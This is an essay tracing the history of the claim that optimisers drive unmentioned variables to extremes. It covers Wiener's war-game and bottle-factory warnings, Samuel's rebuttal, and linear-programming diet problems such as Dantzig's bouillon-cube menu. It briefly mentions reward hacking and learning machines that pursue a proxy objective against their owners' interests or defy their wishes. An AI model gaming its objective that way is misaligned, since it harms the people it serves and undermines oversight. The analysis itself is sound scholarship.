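# The claim that optimisers set unconstrained variables to extreme values: where it came from and how it changed

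## What does the claim say, and how strong can it be?

To optimise something is to search the available options for the one that scores best on a chosen measure. Airlines optimise timetables, and the builders of AI systems optimise numbers that stand for success at a task. Such a number rarely covers everything people care about. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values, and that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. Other writers, before and after him, have made claims that sound similar but are much weaker or much stronger. Telling these claims apart requires a few terms from optimisation.

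### A parcel firm

A parcel firm sets its planning software to make the average delivery as quick as possible. Average delivery time is the *objective*, the quantity that an optimiser minimises or, in other problems, maximises. The firm has forty vans and a yearly budget for equipping them, and its drivers must keep to the speed limit. Each of these is a *constraint*, a condition that every permitted solution must satisfy. The plans that satisfy all the constraints make up the *feasible set*, and the optimum is the plan in that set with the shortest average delivery time. *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, writes the problem as minimising f₀(x) subject to constraints such as fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x lists all the choices and f₀ is the objective.

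The firm said nothing about noise, so noise is an *unmentioned variable*, a feature of the world that the objective does not depend on. The owner lives along the route and cares about noise, as do the other people there. The owner's *true utility* is a function that gives how good every possible state of affairs is by the owner's standards, counting speed, noise, the drivers' health and everything else that matters to the owner. The owner could never write this function down, and so uses delivery time as the software's objective instead. An objective that stands in for true utility is a *proxy*.

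In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth calls a proxy a *subset proxy* if it depends on only some of the features that true utility depends on. Delivery time is a subset proxy. Proxies can also go wrong in other ways. A firm might count both speed and noise but weight them wrongly, or measure something nobody cares about because it usually accompanies something people do care about. Russell's sentence is about leaving things out, so subset proxies are the natural case to examine.

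An *extreme value* is the highest or lowest value that a variable can take within the feasible set. If the law allows vans to drive at any speed from zero to fifty, then fifty is an extreme value, even if it is an ordinary speed for a van.

### Three things "unconstrained" can mean

Russell called the left-out variables "unconstrained". Textbooks use the word to describe a whole problem. Boyd and colleagues, for example, call a problem unconstrained if it has no explicit constraints. Applied to a single variable, the word can cover three situations, and the variable behaves quite differently in each.

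In one of them, the variable is in the objective and has no limit. The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an engineer who asks for the lightest possible structure but forgets to set a minimum thickness for the parts. The computer then makes the thickness negative, because that makes the weight negative too, and every further step in that direction improves the objective. Sometimes no best answer exists. If the task is to minimise −log x over positive x, a larger x always gives a lower score, and Boyd and colleagues call such a problem "unbounded below". But a missing limit does not always push the variable to an extreme. Their slides also include x log x, which has no explicit limit either, and its minimum is at x = 1/e, or about 0.37.

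Noise is different because delivery time does not depend on it. Suppose the equipment budget has to pay for both engines and sound insulation. Only the engines shorten delivery time, and the objective gives no weight to noise, so the quickest plan buys no insulation, even if the last thousand euros spent on engines saves only a second per parcel. *Engineering Design Optimization* also gives a similar everyday example, in which minimising the weight of a vehicle may produce one that is too expensive to manufacture.

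"Unconstrained" is an odd word for insulation, since the firm trades insulation for speed only because its budget is limited. With unlimited money, it could buy both the best engines and the best insulation, and speed would give it no reason to skimp on insulation.

Suppose every colour of paint for the vans costs the same and none makes a van faster. Colour, like noise, is then missing from the objective, but unlike noise, changing it does not affect anything that is in the objective. The optimum therefore does not determine the colour, just as any feasible point is optimal in the slides' limiting case, where the objective is zero. The vans may keep the colour they had or get the first one in the software's list. Nothing pushes the colour towards either end of the spectrum.

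A variable can move from one of these situations to another without any change to the objective. Suppose the firm can bring every van up to the speed limit by spending sixty per cent of its budget on engines. Spending the other forty per cent on engines would save no more time. The firm could spend all of that remainder on insulation, or none, and the score would be the same, so insulation is now like paint. Whether an unmentioned variable comes under pressure depends on which limits bind at the optimum, and a reader can't tell that from the objective alone.

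Whether the result is extreme also depends on which variable one looks at. In the original plan, insulation is at zero, its lowest possible value. Noise is high but probably not at its maximum, because a van with a broken exhaust would be louder still and no quicker. A variable ends exactly at its limit only if every step towards that limit gains something that the objective counts.

### Four strengths

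With these terms in place, the claims that people make about incomplete objectives fall into four versions, weakest first.

| Version | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Possibility claim | Optimising an incomplete objective can give a bad result. |
| Tendency claim | Unmentioned variables will often end at extreme values. |
| Minimum claim | Under stated conditions, every unmentioned feature ends at its lowest possible value. |
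| Unlimited-loss claim | Under stated conditions, true utility ends below any level one cares to name. |

The possibility claim needs only one coherent example, even an invented one, such as the vehicle that costs too much to build. Hardly anyone would dispute this version, but it doesn't help us decide how worried to be about a particular system.

The tendency claim is Russell's, and it is hard to support because "often" leaves open which problems it covers. A direct test would take a sample of optimisation problems, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and count how many unmentioned variables finished at a limit. Without such a test, a writer can offer a mechanism and experience of many cases. Design engineers have some of both. According to *Design Optimized*, the website of a textbook on design optimisation, design models often have their optimum on the boundary, because the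 objective frequently goes steadily up or down as a variable changes. This is useful evidence that extreme solutions are common, but it concerns variables that the objective depends on. It applies to noise only where something like the shared budget connects noise to speed.

Examples from different fields also support the claim. John, Caldwell, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, compare cases from governance, evolutionary competition and AI, and argue that optimising an imperfect proxy in a complex system creates a pressure that drives the proxy away from the goal. Finding the same structure in such distant fields makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show how often proxies fail. To work that out, somebody would also have to count the proxies that served well enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist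 Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe, however, that earlier literature's examples of *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on its objective by a route that its designers did not want, are mostly benign.

The same authors also support a "tends to" claim in another way. They build a mathematical model in which both the environment and the designer's preferences are random, so that a statement about what usually happens has a definite meaning. They then give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe when pursuing virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes. This replaces the missing count with a proof, but one can still doubt whether the world resembles the model.

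The minimum claim covers *every* unmentioned feature, so no number of confirming cases can establish it, and a single exception that meets the conditions would refute it. It therefore needs a proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of it and of the unlimited-loss claim. To apply such a proof to a real firm, one must also show that the firm meets the conditions. One has to describe the features so that more is better (quiet instead of noise, for example), because otherwise the lowest value would sometimes be desirable. The result concerns the state that optimisation approaches in the long run. Neth points out that it gives no information about how fast this happens without further assumptions about the path, so a firm that reviews its plan every month may never get near that state.

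Unlimited loss also requires that true utility have no lower bound. A street, for example, can only get so loud. If each feature of the street has a worst possible level and true utility depends only on those features, then utility has a lower bound and cannot fall "below any level one cares to name". Anyone who claims unlimited loss in a real case has to argue that there is no such bound, or that it is too low to make a practical difference.

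These four versions differ in how much they assert, but not every version includes the one above it in the table, because the possibility and unlimited-loss claims are about bad results, while the tendency and minimum claims are only about where variables end up.

### Extreme is one assertion, bad is another

Neth sets out an argument that is usually left implicit: maximising the proxy drives all unmentioned features to their minimum, and it is bad if they are all at their minimum, so maximising the proxy is bad. The first premise can be proved mathematically, but the second is a judgement about what matters and needs its own defence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are careful about the second premise and note that the outcome in their minimum result "may not even be suboptimal".

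A small example adapted from Neth shows the gap, with speed and quiet replacing the original features, happiness and beauty. Let x be speed and y be quiet, both at least zero, and let the shared resource impose 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An optimiser told to maximise only x pushes it as far as the resource allows, which means taking y down to zero. It stops at x ≈ 4.25, where true utility is also about 4.25.

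Whether this outcome is bad depends on the baseline, and writers on this subject do not all use the same one. If the firm started with x and y both at 3, true utility has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If it started with both at 2, true utility has risen from 4 to 4.25. Either way, the firm ends in the same state, with quiet at its extreme value and true utility about 2.4 below the best feasible level.

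Marklund and colleagues use a more demanding standard because they want to know when an outcome is catastrophic and not merely disappointing. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. They place the threshold for catastrophe between two reference points. The upper one is the value of the grid as people run it now, without the agent. The lower one is the value that would result if a highly capable agent pursued a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. The parcel firm that started at 3 and 3 has made things worse, but by this standard the result may be far from catastrophic.

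Harm can also occur without extreme values. Vans can wake a street at five in the morning without being as loud as vans can be, and a vehicle can cost too much to build without being the most expensive one possible. Many bad outcomes are therefore only weak evidence that variables go to extremes. Extreme values are also weak evidence of harm, and engineers treat them as routine. *Engineering Design Optimization* advises a designer who finds a variable at its bound to check whether the bound is justified, partly because it may be excluding a better design.

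### When one author counts as a source for another

Warnings about getting exactly what one asked for are very old, and it is easy to see influence between them where there was none. A link between two authors therefore counts as documented here only if the later author cites or names the earlier one, and any other similarity counts only as a resemblance.

Neth quotes Russell's sentence in a footnote and writes that it explains the intuition behind the two-premise argument, so the link between them is documented. Russell mentions King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and so do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. But the story is ancient and anyone can use it, so this doesn't show who read whom. The warning in *Engineering Design Optimization* about finding the right answer to the wrong question doesn't show this either, because the textbook treats it as a proverb.

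The rule will miss some real influences, because people pick up ideas from teachers and in conversation and often leave no trace of this in print. A citation shows that the later author knew the earlier text, but the idea may still have come from somewhere else.

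## What did Norbert Wiener warn of?

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular reassurance that people will always stay in charge of machines because machines can produce only what people put into them.

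Wiener thought machines already surprised their makers. His main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces won and freedom to move. It then reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the play that had led to wins. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. The program adjusted its own weights, but the rules of checkers still fixed what counted as winning, and much of what Wiener wrote about purposes depends on that distinction.

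### A victory on points

Wiener expected that armed forces might use learning machines to decide when to start a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons would also change so much in the meantime that the old experience would no longer apply. The machine would therefore have to learn from a war game.

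A war game needs rules for deciding who has won, and the machine would look for the policy that does best under those rules. If they differ from what the country really wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", even national survival. This could happen without the machine breaking down or turning on its owners. Points are a proxy for the national interest, and more practice won't show where the two differ if the game has no penalty for losing the country.

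Wiener returned to the example in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). Goodreads' *Cybernetics Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he says that the values of winning in the game must be the same as those people hold about the outcome of a real war.

Wiener's phrase "every interest" conveys how bad the result could be, and he didn't try to prove it. It sounds like the minimum claim, which covers every unmentioned feature, but he gave no reason why a policy that scores well on points should be bad for each of the country's other interests. Some might survive untouched if harming them wins no points.

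### Too fast to stop

In the 1960 article, Wiener used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to make a point about time, though people usually tell it as a warning about careless commands. In the story, a boy makes a broom carry water for him while his master is away, and he nearly drowns because he can't stop it. If he had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

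Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but send back no signal of the body's position, so the patient can't stand. To prevent a disaster, people must have a way to stop the machine and learn in time that they need to use it. They may learn too late, because a machine may work through its data faster than they can follow.

His next example was a bottle factory programmed for "maximum productivity". Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 more bottles a month than it can sell. The surplus is a nuisance after one month, but it reaches 600,000 bottles after six. The loss grows because the objective was badly chosen, and the longer the owner takes to notice, the larger it gets.

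The bottle factory is the closest of Wiener's examples to the case Russell's sentence describes. The objective is output and doesn't mention unsold stock, but once demand is met, every further bottle adds to that stock. Maximising output therefore pushes the stock as high as the factory can push it. Wiener wrote about the owner learning six months too late that he should have stopped production, rather than drawing a general lesson about quantities that an objective leaves out.

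Soon afterwards, in the sentence that later writers quote, Wiener imagined a machine that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started it, because its action is too fast and irrevocable. Then, he wrote, "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose put into the machine is the one we really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener asked for this near certainty only where nobody can step in. A factory owner who checks the warehouse every Friday can tolerate a rather bad objective.

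### What the wish stories add

Wiener's favourite fable was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A father wishes for £200 on a magic talisman. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works reports that the son has died in an accident there, and hands over £200 as consolation. The 1960 article retells the story briefly, but *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) bases an argument on it. Magic is literal-minded, Wiener wrote, and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". A father who doesn't add the condition that his son must survive will get his money "whether your son lives or dies". Likewise, a machine that plays a war game to win will pursue victory even if it means exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory explicitly includes survival.

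In the terms of optimisation, the father left out a constraint. This explains why the wish doesn't protect his son, but not why the son dies. Winning £200 in a lottery would have satisfied the wish without affecting him. Jacobs connected the money to the son's death for the sake of the plot, by making it compensation. Anyone who uses the story to predict what a machine will do has to show a similar connection, in which the best way to achieve the objective involves changing the thing nobody mentioned. The bottle factory example already includes one.

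Wiener had used the story long before 1964. In 1949 the *New York Times* invited him to describe the coming machine age. According to dusan (2013), in *Norbert Wiener*, a post on the website Monoskop, he rewrote his essay at an editor's request, but the newspaper never published it. The independent scholar Anders Fernstedt found the typescript, *The Machine Age* (1949), in MIT's archives in December 2012. It already cites "The Monkey's Paw", according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. In an extract printed by Vice, Wiener also warns that each degree of independence given to a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance of our wishes.

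The 1954 revision of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* describes both dangers. It distinguishes machines "of the Monkey's Paw type" from those like the bottled djinnee, the spirit in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill whoever frees him. Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, while one that can learn is in no way obliged to make the decisions that people would have made or would accept.

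By 1964 Wiener had changed his mind about part of this. In *God and Golem*, he expected automation to be literal-minded, "in particular" where the devices learn. He didn't explain the change, but the checkers program he discussed at length in the same book may explain it. The program learned a great deal about how to win, while its definition of winning stayed the same. This later view is the one relevant to the history of Russell's claim, which concerns a system that keeps getting better at pursuing a fixed objective.

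### Why incomplete purposes used to be harmless

Wiener also argued in *God and Golem* that a "partial and inadequate view of human purpose" had done little harm only because technical limits kept people from acting on it fully. As engineering removes those limits, the same view becomes more dangerous.

He also pointed out that dangers used to come from one side only. Where hunger is the great threat, producing more food is safe, and nobody needs to say how much would be too much. Once hunger is gone, overproduction and waste become problems. An incomplete objective can thus serve people well for a long time and then stop doing so, even though it hasn't changed. Wiener gave no measurements to support this historical observation, but it is a better argument than the monkey's paw because it includes a reason for the harm to grow.

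Wiener was sceptical of *failsafe* devices as a remedy. Such a device directs a breakdown into a harmless form, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. He wrote that this works for dangers engineers have already recognised but is of very little value against others. He put more trust in feedback that passes through people. We usually get what we want by comparing each intermediate result with what we expected, and turning back if it looks wrong. We can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached the final goal. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over.

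Wiener's discussion of machine translation shows how he would have handled a proxy in practice. A good translation gives its readers the same impression as the original, which is hard to test. He proposed an easier check in which one machine translates English into Danish, a second translates the Danish back, and the result must be recognisably equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary "if not sufficient". Two machines that shared a private code could pass it even if Danish readers couldn't understand the intermediate text. For the time being, he recommended that an expert human translator act as critic and teach the machine through exercises.

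### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote the checkers program and objected to how Wiener had used it. He published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. He added that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

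This is a serious answer to Wiener's djinnee comparison. If a machine cannot have intentions of its own, it cannot defy anyone, and what Wiener says in the same article about slaves coming to dominate their masters is much less convincing.

Samuel's argument hardly answers the bottle factory example. The owner is in trouble because the machine did carry out the intention specified in advance, which fits Samuel's account of how machines work rather well. His "subsidiary" intentions even allow for the policy that wins the war game on points, since that policy follows from rules somebody wrote. But the person who writes a set of rules may not see everything that follows from them. Wiener made this point in *God and Golem*, where he granted that the designer had in one sense built in all of the checkers program's unexpected skill, but denied that the designer must have foreseen it. He noted that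 after a day or so of training, the program had beaten Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period.

Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an early paper by Wiener. In drafts of his comments, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed but complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He also accused people who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

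Yet the early paper had blamed the danger of machines on "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel called that conclusion "still valid" in one draft. Wiener kept to it too. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". The two men therefore largely agreed that people would be at fault. Samuel took this as a reason not to blame the computer, which is fair, but a badly chosen objective does its owner the same harm whoever is to blame.

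### How much Wiener claimed

In the 1960 article Wiener made the possibility claim and supported it with invented cases. In one sentence he went further and predicted what normally happens, writing that one must expect "unsatisfactory" results when two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it. However, "unsatisfactory" is a mild word, and an unsatisfactory result need not involve an extreme value of anything.

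The article makes no general claim about what happens to variables that an objective omits. *The Human Use of Human Beings* uses the word "constraint" for a feature of a machine's behaviour that its builders have fixed rigidly. Wiener warned there that a chess machine that learns without the rules built in as constraints may turn without notice into a machine that does something else entirely. He was describing a change of task, whereas Russell described a system that sticks to its task and pushes other variables to extreme values in the process.

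### Who took him up again

In 2013 a contributor to an online forum about AI risk posted long extracts from Wiener's 1960 article, including the war game and the sentence about the purpose put into the machine. The contributor was struck by their strong overlap with the forum's discussions and compared them with older essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The resemblance alone does not show that Wiener influenced Yudkowsky.

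*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, documents a link between Russell and Wiener by opening with a quotation of Wiener's sentence about purposes. Russell had already used the sorcerer's apprentice in his 2014 piece, but that doesn't show that he had read Wiener by then.

People who doubt that AI threatens humanity can quote Wiener too. The introduction to *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, quotes his remark that the danger to society comes from "what man makes of" the machine. The remark appears in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a few pages after Wiener discusses a governing machine that the Dominican friar Dubarle had imagined. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to seize power on its own, but feared that a few people would use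 it to control the rest.

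## What did linear programmers learn when a limit was missing?

Wiener argued from fables and a made-up bottle factory, but linear programmers had real solutions to look at, some of which were absurd.

A *linear program* is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. This means that each of them multiplies every variable by a fixed number and adds up the results, so the tenth unit of a product earns as much and uses as much material as the first. ("Program" here means a plan, not software.)

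With two variables, one can draw the problem. Each constraint rules out everything on one side of a straight line, and what remains is the feasible set, a polygon that may extend forever in some direction. If profit rises in a direction from a point inside the set, it keeps rising at the same rate, so there is no reason to stop before reaching an edge. Along the edge, profit either rises steadily in one direction, which makes it worth continuing to the next corner, or stays the same, which makes a corner as good as any other point on the edge. So if an optimum exists and the feasible set has a corner, at least one corner is optimal. The same holds for thousands of variables. The *simplex method*, which the mathematician George Dantzig devised in the 1940s for planning in the US Air Force, moves from corner to better corner until no neighbouring corner improves the objective.

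Solutions at corners often leave many variables at zero. Williams (2013), in *Model Building in Mathematical Programming*, describes a factory that can make five products, with limits on grinding, drilling and labour. The most profitable plan is to make 12 units of the first product, 7.2 of the second and none of the other three. Williams adds that with m constraints, one would never expect more than m variables to be above zero. This is a solid reason to expect extreme values, but all five products are in the objective, while Russell's sentence is about variables left out of it.

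### A factory that pollutes

Suppose a factory makes x units of one product and y of another. It earns 3 on each unit of the first and 2 on each of the second, and can make at most 10 units in total. The linear program is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 10, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Profit at these corners is 0, 30 and 20, so the optimum is 10 units of the first product and none of the second.

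The problem so far leaves out pollution. If pollution is 5x + y, the optimum produces 50, and no permitted plan produces more, as Russell's sentence would lead one to expect. But if the second product is the dirty one and pollution is x + 5y, the same plan produces 10, while the permitted plans range from 0, for making nothing, to 50, for making ten units of the second product. Pollution is then at neither end of its range, even though the optimum is still at a corner, because the corner that maximises profit need not maximise or minimise anything else.

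Linearity alone does not make such extremes common either. Suppose the factory has twenty products that compete for the same ten units of capacity, and each pollutes at a different rate, unrelated to its profit. The factory would still make only the most profitable product, but the chance that this is also the dirtiest is one in twenty. That chance rises if polluting makes a product more profitable, for instance because filters cost money. Anyone defending the tendency claim has to argue that such connections are common.

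Like the colour of the parcel firm's vans, the height z of the flagpole outside the factory affects neither profit nor capacity, so every height is optimal. The simplex method, as taught in the textbook chapter *Solving Linear Programming Problems*, would still return z = 0, because it starts such variables at zero and changes one only if that improves the objective. So z takes its lowest possible value only because the method started it there.

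When several corners tie for optimal, the simplex method stops at the first one it finds. The chapter also recommends looking for the others when "intangible factors" missing from the model could be a reason to prefer one of them. This takes account of an unmentioned variable without reducing profit, but it can't help the polluting factory, which has only one optimal plan.

Finally, without the limit of 10 units, there is no largest profit. A thousand units of the first product earn 3,000, and a million earn three million. A linear program is *unbounded* if its objective can improve without end. Pollution can now rise without end too, whichever of the two formulas is right. But an unbounded program has no optimum, so the factory doesn't get a plan to carry out.

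### The cheapest adequate diet

One of the earliest practical problems in this field appeared in *The Cost of Subsistence*, in which the economist George Stigler (1945) asked how cheaply a person could obtain the calories, protein, minerals and vitamins that nutritional studies accepted as adequate. As far as he knew, nobody had worked this out. He had prices for 77 foods and requirements for nine nutrients, but no method for finding the exact minimum, so he eliminated foods by trial and error. His final diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

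Stigler knew that his diets left out taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. In passages quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he explains that professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much as his because they allow for these things. He adds that no one recommends his diets "for anyone, let alone everyone".

Dantzig (1990) reports in *The Diet Problem* that Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested the new simplex method on Stigler's data in the autumn of 1947. The problem had 9 equations in 77 unknowns, and nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days solving it. The optimal diet cost $39.69, only 24 cents less than Stigler's. Gass and Harris (2001) list its five foods in *Stigler's diet problem*. They are the same as Stigler's, except that beef liver replaces evaporated milk, and the amounts of the other 72 foods are zero.

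Susan Garille and Saul Gass later computed new minimum-cost diets from updated prices and nutritional data in *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (2001). They judged that the model represents the situation faithfully but that the validity of its solution is close to zero. The clerks had made no mistake, and the diet does answer Stigler's question, but hardly anyone choosing a diet cares only about cost and nutrients.

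Taste suffers here for the same reason that sound insulation did at the parcel firm, because spending money on it doesn't improve the objective. But the calculation gives no reason to think that the cheapest diet is also the worst-tasting one possible, and someone trying to make food taste bad could surely find something worse than beans and cabbage.

### Vinegar, bouillon and bran

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a linear program choose his meals. Because people on diets are always hungry, he wanted to maximise the feeling of being full, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and entered data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer. The 701 made frequent attempts practical. One solved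 Stigler's problem in 12 minutes in 1953, according to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000).

Dantzig's wife, Anne, had agreed to cook whatever diet the calculation produced. The first one was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source had listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so the formula treated all of it as solid food, and Dantzig decided to stop counting it as a food.

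The next day's diet contained 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out, because it was pure brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day and ran the program again, which gave him two pounds of bran. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, so they limited the bran too, and the following day the program replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Anne then put him on her own diet, which used some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

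Only some of this concerns unmentioned variables. Vinegar was in the objective, but with the wrong figure for its water content. Correct data would have removed most of its advantage even with no limit on it, because vinegar is nearly all water.

Salt was in neither the objective nor the constraints, which is the case Russell's sentence describes. The amount of salt rose because bouillon cubes scored well. They are dry, and they can't have had many calories in Dantzig's data, since 200 fitted within a 1,500-calorie limit. The salt itself probably helped, because it adds weight but no calories. Dantzig doesn't say whether another permitted diet contained even more salt, so the story shows that an unmentioned variable reached a dangerous level, but not an extreme value.

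The doctor's answer also suggests that such limits get left out because they seem unnecessary. The people who wrote the requirements were writing for readers who already avoided brine, but that background knowledge was not in the program. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Bassi, 1976) lists sixteen nutrients in place of Stigler's nine and still omits sodium.

Dantzig's repair was rather narrow, since he limited the bouillon cubes and not the salt. Another salty food could have replaced them, much as molasses replaced bran. The version of the diet problem in the NEOS Guide, an online guide to optimisation, sets maximum as well as minimum amounts for nutrients. A maximum for sodium covers every salty food, including those nobody has thought of, though someone still has to think of limiting sodium.

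The worst harm from these errors was a mouthful of brine. Dantzig found each one within a day because a person read the menu before anyone ate it. Wiener wanted people to check intermediate results in this way.

Dantzig wrote that the limit of three bouillon cubes was "how upper bounds on variables in linear programming first began". He was telling a funny story about four decades later, in what Wallingford and Masters (2025) call an autobiographical essay. An upper bound on a variable is an ordinary linear constraint, and nothing in the mathematics would have kept anyone from writing one earlier. The remark is good evidence of how Dantzig remembered the episode, but only documents from the time could establish who first used such bounds.

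The story has also changed in retelling. Dantzig gives the amount of vinegar as 500 gallons (about 1,900 litres), but *Optimized Diet*, a section of a textbook on linear programming, gives it as "several liters" and adds that the truth of the story is "not entirely out of the question". Locks (1980) places the 1947 calculation at RAND, whereas Dantzig says it was done under Laderman at the National Bureau of Standards.

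### Sodium with the numbers attached

Another diet problem allows a better test because all of its data are public. Dominguez Velad's *Diet and Other Input Models* adapts an example from a textbook on the modelling language AMPL. A shopper chooses among eight kinds of precooked dinner and wants to meet a week's requirements for four vitamins as cheaply as possible. The optimum is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, which cost $88.20.

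The first version of the problem has no limit on sodium, and the macaroni diet contains 55,160 mg of it. That is well above the 40,000 mg limit that Dominguez Velad later adds.

The macaroni diet's sodium level isn't extreme, though. It is above the minimum for a permitted diet, which is 19,460 mg, from seventy ham dinners that also meet every vitamin requirement. There is no maximum, because the first version lets the shopper buy as many dinners as she likes. The diet's sodium level is a by-product of choosing the cheapest source of vitamins, as pollution was a by-product in the case where the second product was the dirty one.

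Dominguez Velad then requires between 2 and 10 packages of each dinner, sets minimum and maximum calories and limits sodium to 40,000 mg. No diet meets all these constraints, so he raises the sodium limit to 50,000 mg. The new optimum costs about $118, and its sodium adds up to 50,000 mg, exactly the limit. Surprisingly, sodium reached an extreme value only after it was constrained.

In a linear program, a constraint that changes the optimum usually does so by holding some quantity at its limit, so each limit has to be a value the modeller would accept in the solution. The second diet contains as much sodium as the rules allow, and that amount is fine if 50,000 mg is safe.

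### Infinite profit as an error message

Textbooks treat an unbounded program mainly as a sign that the modeller has made a mistake. *Solving Linear Programming Problems* remarks that "even linear programming has not discovered a way of making infinite profits", and says that the modeller has probably left out relevant constraints or stated them incorrectly. *Quantitative Techniques* says that an unbounded solution always means the problem was formulated incorrectly, since no real problem has infinite returns. Williams says only that a correctly formulated unbounded model is very unlikely. He adds that the missing constraints may be "so obvious as to be forgotten", such as that a factory can't make something out of nothing.

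These textbooks infer a missing limit from an infinite profit, but a limit can be missing even when the profit is finite. Dantzig's program had no limit on salt and still had an optimum, because other limits capped the number of bouillon cubes. The polluting factory has a finite profit of 30, and in both cases the computer reports success.

In *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs*, the agricultural economist Bruce McCarl (1998) writes that unbounded programs are typically easy to diagnose, because the software at least reports that something is wrong. His example is a model of two farms that raise cattle and grow crops. He removes the limits on rented land and enters the cattle price in cents instead of dollars, which makes profit unbounded. To find the cause, he caps the profitable activities at a million units each and solves the model again. In the new solution, one farm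 feeds a million cattle and rents about 900,000 units of land to grow their feed. One very profitable activity can thus increase others, and McCarl warns that the variable that hits the cap may not be the one with the error.

He considers a program harder to deal with when it has an optimum but the solution is unrealistic. In another version of the farm model, he enters one farm's corn yield in pounds instead of bushels. The program still has an optimum, so the software gives no warning. To notice the problem, the modeller must already have some idea of what a sensible farm looks like.

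Williams's passage on checking models comes closest to Russell's sentence. He writes that someone optimising a quantity expects to use certain resources "to their limit", and that the solution is then "fairly likely" to violate physical restrictions that the modeller ignored or got wrong. He finds this useful, and suggests solving the same model several times with different objectives, even contrived ones, to expose other missing constraints. He also suggests showing managers an implausibly good plan and asking them to explain why it is impossible.

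Williams taught people to build such models, and his "fairly likely" describes a tendency about as strong as Russell's "often". But he was writing about restrictions that hold whether or not anyone writes them down. A plan that ignores one of these will fail when somebody tries to carry it out, if nobody objects sooner. The polluting factory can carry out its plan, so Williams's test of asking managers why a plan is impossible would not reveal the problem. Somebody would have to ask the managers, or better still their neighbours, whether they would *like* the result.

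The passage is in the fifth edition of Williams's book, which came out a year before Russell's sentence, but the resemblance doesn't establish a link between them. This report also found no documented case of a writer on AI safety citing Dantzig's diet. An economics blog, *Conversable Economist*, does connect the diet with AI. It concludes that computers, and now artificial intelligence, will solve a problem as people have stated it, which may give ridiculous results if they left out something too obvious to mention. The post recommends that people keep judging the results, but it also defends the exercise because even a flawed menu can suggest dishes nobody would otherwise have considered.

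## How did AI safety writers put the idea before Russell's sentence?

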